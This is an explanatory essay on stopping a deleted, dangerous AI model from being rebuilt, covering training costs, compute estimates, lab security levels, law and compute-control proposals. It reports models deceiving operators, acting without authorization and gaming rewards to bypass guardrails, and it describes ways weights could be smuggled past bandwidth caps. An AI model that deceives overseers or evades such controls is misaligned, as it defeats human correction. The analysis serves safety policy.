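# Preventing a dangerous AI system from being rebuilt: control of training methods, computing power and research

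## What it takes to build a dangerous AI system a second time

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Anyone with the file and enough computer chips can run the model. Deleting the file or locking it away stops people from running that model, but not from making another like it. Rebuilding means producing a system with the same dangerous abilities or tendencies as an earlier one, by the same route or a different one. To prevent it, someone has to keep at least one ingredient of AI development (training methods, computing power, data or people) out of reach for long enough to matter.

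Suppose a laboratory trains a model and finds in testing that it can break into well-defended computer networks, and that it lies to its operators about what it has done. The laboratory deletes every copy. A milder case occurred in September 2026, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, chose not to release a model named GPT-6.1 Astra; according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026), the company said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI withheld its model, where the imagined laboratory destroys one. Even so, most of what produced the deleted model remains:

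- The methods. People on the staff know which network design, mix of data, settings and order of stages worked, and these choices together make up the training recipe. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research organisation RAND, point out that such knowledge sits in code, documents, conversations and people's heads all at once, whereas a company can keep its weights on a few secured servers.
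- The code that ran the training, which other projects at the laboratory probably still use.
- The data, or at least the list of places it came from. Much of it is public text that anyone can collect again.
- The chips, which move on to the next job.
- The staff, with their tacit knowledge: the skill that people gain by doing the work and that written descriptions do not fully convey.
- Earlier models. These include the checkpoints, copies of the half-trained weights that engineers save along the way in case a run crashes. A laboratory that deletes only the finished model has left itself a model that is nearly finished.
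- The knowledge that it can be done. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a group that tracks trends in AI, compares this to the four-minute mile: after one laboratory makes a breakthrough, others see that it is possible and pour effort into it. The essay's best example is AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release with limited public information to go on.

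Only some of these ingredients belong to the laboratory. Its rivals have their own chips, staff, code and models, and if the laboratory publicly explains why it deleted the model, they also learn what to aim for.

The need for staff may be shrinking. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a leading model into engineering (writing the code, running the machines) and research (deciding which experiments to run and reading the results). By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that the company merged, but it still lagged well behind people at choosing which goals to pursue. Someone rebuilding a system needs less of that judgement than its first developers did, because the goal is to reproduce a system that already exists.

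### The stages of training

Training starts with pretraining. The developer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. The average error is called the "loss", and it falls as the model captures more of the patterns in the text. Pretraining needs an enormous amount of text and thousands of chips wired closely together, because the chips have to keep exchanging results.

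The Chinese company DeepSeek (2024) gave an unusually full account of one such run, for its model V3. It pretrained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens in under two months, using a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours, about 96 percent of the total. Extending the length of text the model can handle at once to 128,000 tokens took another 119,000 chip-hours.

Everything after pretraining is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining yields a raw model that compresses the information in text,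 and reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. This stage needs less text than pretraining, but it requires a large stock of tasks that can be scored reliably and chips to run the model's repeated attempts.

Post-training took only 5,000 chip-hours for V3, but that figure is a misleading guide to other models. DeepSeek transferred reasoning skill into V3 from another of its models, R1, by distillation (training one model on another's outputs), and the figure excludes the chip-hours used to make R1. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists a reinforcement-learning stage for the Chinese model MiniMax-M1 that used 512 H800 chips for three weeks, or about 258,000 chip-hours, roughly fifty times the V3 figure.

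Post-training can also account for much of a model's ability. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal index of ability, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), a news report on Kaplan's post. The test conditions varied somewhat, so the exact gaps deserve little weight. A rebuilder who obtains a pretrained model skips the stage that was most expensive for V3, but may still lack the post-training that made the original dangerous.

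### Copying the weights, repeating the recipe, or taking another route

Someone who wants the deleted model's capabilities might try to copy its weights. Copying requires a thief or an insider and some storage, but no training, and it produces the same model. Deleting the weights prevents this completely, provided that no copy got out earlier.

Someone could also gather similar data and repeat the same training stages with the same settings, producing a system much like the original. Deleting the original does not directly prevent this. The rebuilder needs the training method, the chips and people able to carry it out, so keeping methods secret and controlling chips both make rebuilding harder.

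The remaining possibility is to reach the same abilities by a different method, without learning the original one. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, an earlier model from Meta that performed about as well as V3 or worse. Llama took 30.84 million chip-hours to train, while V3 took 2.788 million, about an eleventh as many, on chips with slower connections between them. V3 also has a different design. It is a "mixture of experts", a network that uses only a fraction of its weights for each token, and it did much of its arithmetic at lower precision. Meta could not have prevented this by keeping every detail of Llama's training secret. Public benchmarks measure a limited range of skills, and two models with equal scores can differ in the one ability that worries people. But someone who wants to rebuild a particular ability, such as breaking into networks,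 can train for that and ignore the rest.

The points so far are about a system's abilities and may not hold for its tendencies, such as lying to operators or acting without permission. There are arguments on both sides.

A model's dangerous traits may be harder to repeat because they seem to depend on details. OpenAI had full access to its own earlier recipes when it built GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model was less prone to laziness but had "regressed" on deception and on asking for authorization, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026). It did not always tell users truthfully what it had done, and it sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. If OpenAI could not keep these traits steady from one model to the next, an outsider working from a partial recipe might well fail to reproduce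 them, or might produce different ones.

On the other hand, the training method itself may produce some bad tendencies. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, which sometimes includes cheating. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, describes models that get better at gaming their rewards as they become more capable, to the point of bypassing safety guardrails. Anyone who uses the same kind of training to reach the same level of ability would then risk producing the same fault unintentionally, and might be less skilled at noticing it. A careless or hostile builder can also leave out the part of post-training that teaches restraint.

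Neither account rests on a controlled comparison, in which someone trains the same model several times and counts how often a tendency returns. The second argument seems stronger for tendencies that training rewards, such as cheating on tests, and the first seems stronger for more unusual or specific ones. The difference matters considerably for policy, because every competent rebuilder who reaches the same level of ability will reproduce a danger that comes from the ability itself. If the danger instead comes from a quirk of one training run, deleting the model may have removed it, at least until the next run produces a quirk of its own.

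### Why the second build is cheaper

Most of the computing that goes into a new model happens before the final training run that produces it. Researchers test designs at small scale, discard most of them, generate artificial data, and train models that are never released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share of research and development computing spending that three companies put into final training runs. For OpenAI in 2024, the share was 9.6 percent, or roughly $500 million out of $5 billion. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies, it was 22.6 and 12.3 percent.

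Training a model can cost far less than the research and equipment behind it, as DeepSeek-V3 shows. DeepSeek priced the full training of V3 at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 each. The company said this excluded "prior research and ablation experiments" (an ablation removes one component to see what it contributed), but the figure was widely repeated in January 2025 as the cost of the model. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that the company had spent more than $500 million on AI chips over its history. It put total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million.

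These numbers do not contradict each other, but none of them is the cost of developing V3 from scratch. The servers also trained other models, answered users' questions and ran trading for High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded DeepSeek. The development cost lies somewhere between $5.6 million and the larger sums, and outsiders cannot estimate it precisely. Patel and colleagues identify one part of it, the several months a whole team spent developing multi-head latent attention, a technique that sharply cuts the memory a model needs while it runs. DeepSeek then published the equations, so a second builder can read them in an afternoon and know before starting that the technique works at full scale.

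If a copier could skip every experiment, a second build would cost between a tenth and a quarter as much in computing as the first, based on the shares Denain and Wu found. No actual copier saves that much. MiniMax and Z.ai are both followers that can learn from the leaders' publications and products, yet both still spend far more on experiments than on final runs. MiniMax spends a larger share on final runs than OpenAI does, which is consistent with followers saving on exploration, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the question. Some of the experiments are also useful for future models, so charging all of them to the current one overstates what a copier saves.

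A rebuilder still saves some money, and one with narrow aims may save more than a company would, because it does not need a polished product, broad skills or safety testing. Better training methods and the use of other models' outputs can reduce the cost further. Saving time is harder. Epoch AI notes that even a company that learned every secret of a new model on the day it was released would have to do its own training run, which might take three months.

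### From operations to chips

Proposals to control AI development usually state their limits in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Pretraining takes about six operations per token for each active weight: two to make the prediction and four to work out how the weight should change. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token, and it was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Epoch AI therefore multiplied 6 by 37 billion by 14.8 trillion and got about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

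Turning such a number into chips takes one division:

chips = total operations ÷ (useful operations per second per chip × seconds of training)

The Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of recent years, can in theory perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Real training runs achieve much less, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 40 percent of the peak, a chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip performs roughly 3.5 × 10²¹ operations. Training a model that takes 10²⁶ operations therefore requires about 29,000 chips for 100 days, and one that takes 10²⁴ requires about 290.

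| Training compute | H100 chips for 100 days | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | about 290 | about $1.4 million |
| 10²⁶ operations | about 29,000 | about $140 million |

V3's training provides a check on the speed. Dividing its operations by its pretraining chip-hours gives about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each H800, a chip with the same computing power as the H100 but slower links. V3 used 8-bit arithmetic for much of the work, which is faster, so 40 percent is somewhat optimistic for a builder who doesn't use it. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent for pretraining on H800s, which would raise the 29,000 chips to between 33,000 and 78,000. They assume a lower percentage for reinforcement learning, where much of the time is spent generating attempts.

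The calculation also assumes that every chip works on the same job without interruption, and it covers only one successful run, without experiments or failed attempts. But a longer run would need fewer chips. A builder willing to wait a full year could perform 10²⁶ operations with about 7,900.

Both rows of the table correspond to real models. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Kaplan's figures, reported by Radar Digital. The smaller total, 10²⁴, is about a third of what V3 took. A cluster of 29,000 chips fills a large data centre, while 290 chips fit in 37 ordinary eight-chip servers. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power together probably hold less than half of the world's AI compute.

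### Four positions

People who accept that deletion is not enough disagree about which ingredient to withhold, and whether to withhold any. Some would have laboratories guard their training methods through vetting, compartmentalization and other measures. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues arrange these measures in five levels of security but leave open which secrets deserve the effort. Others would control compute and publish the methods, as in Plan A, a scheme for joint US–Chinese regulation that the blog Planned Obsolescence describes as an arms control deal. According to the summary by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, the reasoning is that openness is safe while inspectors monitor every cluster big enough to exploit what is published. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would restrict both compute and methods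 by capping training compute, tracking chips and legally banning research that leads toward AI far beyond human ability. Still others would stop relying on withholding ingredients and prepare for dangerous systems to spread. They expect, as Epoch AI does, that whatever the best models can do will probably be widely available within a year, so they would put the effort into resilience, meaning measures that limit the harm a dangerous system can do once others have it.

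## The case for guarding the training methods

Stealing a model's weights gives a thief only that model, but a thief who learns how the laboratory trained it can use the method again on every later model, and nobody can delete that knowledge. For this reason, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that American laboratories should guard their methods as closely as a government guards the plans of a new bomber, and should start years before their weights needed the same protection.

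His point about timing is that the methods behind a truly dangerous model can leak long before its weights exist. Losing the weights of GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, would have done little lasting harm in his view, because a better model would soon replace it. The methods behind a dangerous model take years to work out, and all that time researchers write them down, test them and talk about them. A laboratory that tightens its security in the month it trains the model may still save the weights, but the methods may have leaked two years earlier.

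Aschenbrenner also estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by about half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of a little over three. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use nearly the same rate. They say the compute that language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a factor of 2.8 a year. Compounded at Aschenbrenner's rate, an outsider cut off from two years of new methods needs ten times as many chips, and one cut off for four years needs a hundred times as many, or 29,000 chips instead of 290. He compared this with American export controls on chips, which he guessed had raised Chinese laboratories' computing costs about threefold. A single year of leaked methods would cancel that increase. These multiples are upper limits because they assume that the outsider discovers no new methods independently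 in the meantime.

He thought such secrets could be kept. Perhaps a few dozen people at a laboratory need the working details of any one breakthrough, even if many more know the basic idea, and a company can vet and monitor a group that small. Quantitative trading firms keep similar secrets, although an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out their advantage. Their task is easier in one respect, since the public cannot buy access to a product built on their secrets. He did not expect companies to keep secrets from the most capable foreign agencies without government help.

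The usual objection is that security slows research. Aschenbrenner answered that the slowdown is a collective problem. A laboratory that gives up a tenth of its speed for security falls behind its rivals, so none wants to go first. If all of them do it, the country keeps nine-tenths of its progress to itself instead of sharing all of it. A laboratory with a lead of a year or two can also stop to study something alarming in a new system, which it probably couldn't do with a lead of only a month or two.

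Aschenbrenner was worried about the Chinese government. Preventing anyone from rebuilding a deleted system also requires guarding against competing laboratories nearby, which hire from the same pool of researchers. The protective measures are largely the same, but they have to keep out more people.

He predicted that American laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in mid-2026. The American lead is short. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. But a short lead does not prove theft, because methods also spread through publication and independent discovery. Security specialists have taken up the problem he described but have not adopted his order of priorities. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a company could reasonably protect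 its weights at the fourth of their five security levels and its methods only at the second, if it judges that thieves are more likely to go after the weights. They also call it "highly contested" whether the world is better off when broadly useful methods spread.

### What there is to guard

The RAND study, which appeared in July 2026, defines algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve an AI system's efficiency, performance or ease of deployment. The definition leaves out weights, raw data and anything already public. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues divide insights by the stage at which developers use them:

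- Pretraining and training-time insights include network designs, ways of cleaning data at scale, and scaling laws, which predict how much a model will improve with more compute and data. These have brought large, lasting gains in the past, and often many people on a research team need them to do their jobs.
- Post-training insights improve a model that already exists, usually at low cost and sometimes by a large margin. An example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its further training.
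- Inference and deployment insights make a finished model cheaper to run or get better work out of it, for instance by having it reason in steps or by connecting it to tools.

A rebuilder with few chips may care most about the last two kinds. They cost little to apply, so small teams or even individuals could use them to strengthen a base model that anyone can download, without paying for a full training run.

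How hard an insight is to protect depends on its size, access, medium and observability. Someone can memorise an idea that fits into a few lines and take it out of the company, but they can't do that with a training system of tens of thousands of lines. Access is the number of people who need the insight for their work. The medium is the form it takes, from source code to an expert's memory. Observability is how much outsiders can infer from the product. A subtle training trick may leave no trace in a model's behaviour, but once a company sells a model that reasons at length before it answers, everyone knows that such models work.

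The insight's value to a thief also depends on its transferability and shelf life. Transferability is how easily it carries over to other models, chips and tasks. Shelf life is how long it gives an advantage before something better replaces it or somebody else finds it independently, which can range from weeks to years depending on the insight.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. The attention mechanism of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is widely useful but compact, and participants in their workshop thought an idea of this sort could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A company that protects only a few obvious secrets will therefore leave some of its most important ones unguarded.

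A stolen training recipe is of little use to a thief without compute, data and engineers, but the thief can still sell it to someone who has them.

### How an attacker might get hold of it

The RAND team consulted 20 experts to find out which attacks to worry about. Ten came to a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten contributed in writing. They judged which attacks each class of attacker could carry out and which defences would work. The researchers then looked for expected attacks that the defences would not stop. The team also interviewed eight experts at greater length.

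The result is a catalogue of 44 attack methods in nine categories. Four concern ordinary computer security: running unauthorized code on a company's machines, misusing its employees' credentials, undermining its access control system, and bypassing that system. Another covers weaknesses specific to AI, such as an internal coding assistant that has read the whole codebase and reveals a secret to an employee who should not know it. The other four are human intelligence (bribery, blackmail, planted job candidates, friendly questions), surveillance and other access to data or networks, physical break-ins, and attacks through suppliers.

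Thirty-eight of the 44 attacks come from RAND's earlier study of how to protect weights. The six new ones exist mainly because people can pass on an insight by talking, but not a file of several hundred billion numbers. The experts ranked human intelligence (spying through people) as the most serious threat. They also thought even amateurs could carry out several of the attacks, because these rely on the defender's carelessness and need little skill.

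All of this is expert judgement, and nobody tried the attacks on a real laboratory. The group also leaned heavily towards security. Its participant list has four security engineers, four heads of security, three specialists in human intelligence and one AI researcher. The panel seems well suited to judging how secrets escape, but less so to judging how much secrecy slows research.

### Five levels of protection

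Brass-Gershovich and colleagues match five levels of protection to five classes of attacker. Each level includes the measures of those below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
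| 4 | Leading state agencies in their routine work | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Insiders belong in the third row, even though they have far less money, because they already have access that an outside group would have to gain.

The RAND team illustrates the levels by following one request through an imaginary company. One of the company's teams has developed a recipe that reaches a given ability with much less compute than competitors need. Dr Chen, who helps choose training data on another team, wants to know how the savings depend on the data mix.

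At level 1 the company has ordinary good security, with two-step logins, encrypted messages and software that looks for intruders. Dr Chen opens the other team's files and reads the entire recipe. Researchers hardly notice these measures, but every employee can read the recipe too, so an attacker needs to take over only one account.

Level 2 closes the common security gaps. The company limits access by role, manages and encrypts employees' devices, and follows a formal exit procedure when people leave. Staff share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it. Dr Chen's manager now asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary of how the savings vary with the data. The burden is small, and the limits on sharing depend mostly on managers' good sense.

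At level 3 the company divides its secrets into compartments, each with a codeword, a list of authorized people and its own non-disclosure agreement. Software labels the files and logs every transfer between compartments. The company bans personal devices and removable storage from AI research, and it monitors employees' activity on its systems for signs of theft. When someone cleared for the recipe writes Dr Chen a summary that leaves out the techniques, the monitoring system raises an alert because their compartments have never exchanged anything before. Researchers start to feel the constraints at this level, though defence contractors already work under similar ones.

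At Level 4, each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an intruder who controls every server in one cannot read the data in another. Research on the secrets moves to machines with no internet connection, in rooms shielded against radio signals and eavesdropping. Two authorized people must approve Dr Chen's request, and her copy of the summary carries a hidden mark that identifies her if it leaks. Staff must report certain relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel, submit publications for review and work from home only at approved addresses. The company also gives up AI coding assistants that run on outside servers. Unless it can run a good one inside the secure site, this is a bigger loss now that AI writes much of a laboratory's code.

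By level 5, Dr Chen does not know who works on the recipe. Her question goes through an administrative office whose staff may not see technical content. Two researchers in a separate building prepare the answer, a security officer checks it, and someone carries it by hand to an agreed exchange point. Remote work ends, and people with access to certain insights need government clearance or something equivalent, which normally excludes foreign nationals. Some may have to live on site. Staff must follow the security rules even when systems are down and an exception would fix them. Even so, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations by the strongest states.

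The levels differ mainly in compartmentalization, the division of knowledge so that few people, or none, hold all of it. This limits what a spy gains from any one success. One operation may be enough to take everything from a company without compartments, but a spy would need ten to do the same at a company with ten strict compartments. Compartmentalization helps prevent rebuilding because a person who knows only one part of a recipe cannot repeat the whole. It helps less against someone who is missing only one part. Strict compartments also prevent researchers from combining ideas from several areas, which is often how AI research advances.

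The experts agreed on compartmentalization, the importance of vetting and monitoring staff, and most of the measures at levels 1 and 2. They disagreed about physical security. Several people from conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, whereas most of those from intelligence work considered them essential against states. Measures that hurt productivity caused the sharpest arguments. Both sides mostly accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether a given company's secrets justify the disruption.

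The RAND study describes the protection needed against a given attacker but, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues state, leaves each organization to decide which insights to protect. That decision is difficult for a laboratory worried about a dangerous model being rebuilt. It may not know which part of the training recipe made the model dangerous until after it has trained and tested the model, and by then hundreds of employees may know that part.

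### Anthropic's delay

Security work also takes time, and in November 2026 Anthropic gave up some of its lead to do it. The company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend), according to the announcement reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on stronger models to alignment and related projects.

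The announcement covers weights but does not mention methods. The two overlap, because a thief can learn some of the training techniques from a stolen model, and RAND assumes in its levels for insights that a laboratory has already protected its weights. Six weeks is enough to fix configurations and restrict access, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks required at the highest levels to take years. A laboratory that wants them therefore has to begin long before it has anything dangerous to protect. This supports Aschenbrenner's point about starting early, for weights as much as for methods.

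One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Nothing public rules this out. American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so if the delay is as serious as Amodei describes, it shows why a cautious laboratory would want to keep its methods secret. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a halt to AI development but argues for slowing down enough to build it safely. A laboratory can slow down for longer if its competitors are not using its methods to catch up.

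### What the law can do

A company that guards its methods can use trade-secret law. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets it sue anyone who takes its secrets by improper means, and the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes the theft a crime, with up to 15 years in prison if the thief meant to benefit a foreign government. The protection covers only information that is valuable because others do not know it and that the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. The precautions in RAND's lower levels therefore also help in court, where a company that had posted its recipes in a chat channel open to the whole staff would have a weaker case.

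Trade secret law has large gaps as a barrier to rebuilding a dangerous AI system. It permits independent discovery and the reverse engineering of a lawfully obtained product. A court cannot stop people from taking a new job merely because of what they know, and California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not enforce most noncompete agreements. The law also leaves the company that owns a secret free to sell or publish it, however dangerous it is.

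A court cannot make a stolen secret unknown again. According to a US indictment, Google engineer Linwei Ding copied material from the company's source files into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid immediate detection. A jury convicted him in January 2026, years after the copying. The prospect of prison may well deter other employees, but it has less effect on someone who has already moved abroad.

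Export controls go further because they can restrict a technology's owners as well as thieves. On 16 October 2026 China proposed such controls on 23 AI technologies. Aschenbrenner had written about secrets flowing from America to China, but these controls would protect China's own secrets. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that one official aim is to prevent misuse, including by systems that write and modify malicious software on their own. The draft would ban the export of methods for building such systems and require a licence to export other technologies, such as AI methods for finding software flaws.

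According to the journalist 荣 (2026) in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for a Chinese magazine, the core technology of a large model would need a licence if the model took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least 2 trillion weights, or ranks among the ten most capable in the world. The compute test alone would miss many models, including most of Anthropic's from 2026, and the ranking test helps to fill that gap.

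The draft also covers the ways know-how can leave with a company. Until the final list takes effect, the commerce ministry's notice, 商务部 (2026), requires exporters to register foreign sales of listed technologies, licences to use them abroad, and changes that put their owner under foreign control. 荣 traces part of this to Manus, a Chinese AI agent developer that moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators prohibited the sale in April 2026, and Manus abandoned it in August.

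But the draft exempts anything already in the public domain through open-source releases or academic papers. 荣 expects the rules to leave DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which ranks in the world's top ten models, essentially untouched because anyone can already download its weights. Companies could also keep publishing. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) quotes a ministry spokesperson who promised near-automatic licences for releasing AI technology as open source. A Chinese company could therefore release a restricted method to the public with little more than a notification, even if it would need permission to sell that method to a single foreign buyer.

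## The case for controlling compute, with the methods published or banned

Chips are easier to track than training methods, which a laboratory can guard only by watching every person who knows them. A chip stays where its owner puts it, the largest clusters use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and only a few factories can make the best chips. Two proposals start from this difference. Both would have the United States and China count the world's AI chips and inspect the buildings that hold them, but they differ on research. Plan A, which appeared in July 2026 as the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, would publish nearly all training methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would ban most of the research that produces new methods.

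### Plan A's deal over chips

Plan A is a recommendation from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. It is told as a year-by-year story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote a little of the plan's text, explains the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips. They also find existing chips (the planners think 98.5 percent could be traced) and move them to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can see what the other is computing. Alexander expects the monitoring technology to take another year or two to develop.

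Companies would keep training models in these buildings, but both governments would limit how capable the models could be and raise that limit at the same pace. In the mid-2030s, the governments would stop raising the limit at about the level of the most gifted humans, and use those systems to work on alignment before allowing anything stronger.

The planners do not expect the deal to last. Alexander points out that the Iran nuclear agreement barely survived two years, and that even the American–Russian limits on nuclear arsenals, which held for decades, expired in 2026. A government might also secretly train a military AI on the missing 1.5 percent of chips, though the team calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to reach runaway progress. As chips and methods improve, a university's hardware may eventually be enough to train a dangerous model, and anyone could then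 hide the chips they need. The deal therefore has to achieve its purpose within a decade or two.

A hidden project can copy a published method but not a data centre. The planners therefore want most of the progress under Plan A to come from adding monitored chips, and they want to hold back new methods.

### Four ways to handle the methods

The planners compare four arrangements for research. Under all four, each government must be able to check the other's chip use without trusting it, and the weights must be safe from state spies. The planners also want the public to keep access to the best models.

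| Option | Who learns the methods | New models | Share of progress in methods that leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost everyone, at once | Yes | about 67% |
| Filtered transparency | People on site; outsiders get edited reports | Yes | about 47% |
| Algorithmic security | People on site, who may not leave | Yes | about 14% |
| Shut it all down | Nobody, since large-scale research stops | No | nothing new to leak |

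They recommend the first, which divides data centres into two kinds. Inference data centres only run finished models that the regulators have approved, for chatbots, software agents or robots. These centres may accept any request but release only verified outputs. All training and experiments take place in research data centres, which are more dangerous because someone could use them to start a rapid cycle of AI improving AI. Each research site is a campus where several technology companies each own and run their buildings, and American and Chinese auditors make sure that each company logs its activity.

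The logs and other records go into three databases:

- The opaque internal database holds the weights, the intermediate numbers a model produces as it runs, some of the training data and some settings. No person can look inside it, not even the company's own researchers.
- The transparent internal database holds everything else, including code, prompts and the written reasoning of AI models. Only people on the campus can read it directly.
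- The public database records everything that goes in or out. Anyone can ask for an item from the transparent internal database, or have an AI search it and write a report, and the answer then becomes public too.

Members of the public could also buy computing time on the campus and run experiments on half-trained models, with the same access as a company's researchers.

To keep the weights from being sent out with this information, the planners would cap outgoing data at about one megabyte per second. People would bid for the bandwidth in a continuous auction. The cap works because weights take up much more data than methods. A training program of 50,000 lines takes up perhaps two megabytes and could be sent in two seconds. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights, at one byte each, would take nearly eight days to send using all the bandwidth.

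At one megabyte per second, getting V3's weights out over the network would take only eight days. Alexander's estimate of decades holds only for much larger files, or for a thief who can use only a small part of the channel. A thief who hid V3's weights in one percent of the traffic would need about two years. The cap therefore depends on auditors noticing when a single buyer takes out too much. The weights also have to travel from the research sites to the inference sites over a much faster link, which needs its own protection.

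Filtered transparency puts the researchers and the chips behind a guarded boundary. Auditors' reports can leave after both countries have approved and edited them, and weights can leave for an inference site. Researchers can also go home, and the planners expect most leaks to come from them. To prevent this, algorithmic security keeps researchers and auditors on site and cuts off their outside communication. It also restricts the auditors' reports, because someone could hide encoded pieces of the weights in them. Outsiders then learn so little that they have to trust the auditors on everything. The fourth option, a ban on research that needs large amounts of compute, is close to MIRI's proposal. In the Plan A story, the ban is in force for about six months in 2029.

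The leak figures are very rough guesses by planners who say they are not security experts and would like to see forecasts from people who are. Even full publication does not reach 100 percent, apparently because some improvements consist of large datasets that would stay in the opaque database. The figure for filtered transparency is surprising, because guarded campuses and edited reports would keep back only 20 percentage points more than publishing almost everything.

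How much a leak helps a hidden project depends on how fast methods are improving. Suppose that the leading laboratories cut the compute needed for a given result threefold each year, roughly the recent rate, and treat the planners' shares as fractions of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Over five years, the compute needed by a project relying entirely on leaks would fall about 40-fold under total transparency, 13-fold under filtered transparency and twofold under algorithmic security. If regulators held the improvement to a factor of 1.5 a year, the reduction under total transparency would be only about fourfold. Slowing the discovery of methods could therefore do more than filtering them. The planners reason similarly, and their main defence against leaks is to have fewer new methods to leak.

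### Why the planners would publish

Kokotajlo's team fears bad regulation more than covert projects. Under the deal, governments would repeatedly have to make difficult technical decisions about which abilities are too dangerous, whether to allow a new network design that learns from less data but is also easier to inspect, and whether to accept companies' safety cases, their arguments that a given system is safe enough. If the methods are secret, the only experts with up-to-date knowledge work for the companies being regulated. Showing the methods to rival companies helps, because they are glad to point out a competitor's recklessness, but all of them would prefer lighter rules for the industry. Publishing the methods would let any competent outsider find flaws in a safety case and let courts check whether a regulator treated a company fairly.

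Planned Obsolescence gives some evidence of how limited access works today. Its writer works at METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems, and helped produce METR's Frontier Risk Report. METR had to show the companies in advance why each question mattered, so it could not simply ask them to describe their training. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months only a small group at METR could discuss the material, and when more colleagues saw it, they raised many points that were new to the group. This is one participant's account, but the problem would be worse under an agreement, because much more would depend on the answers.

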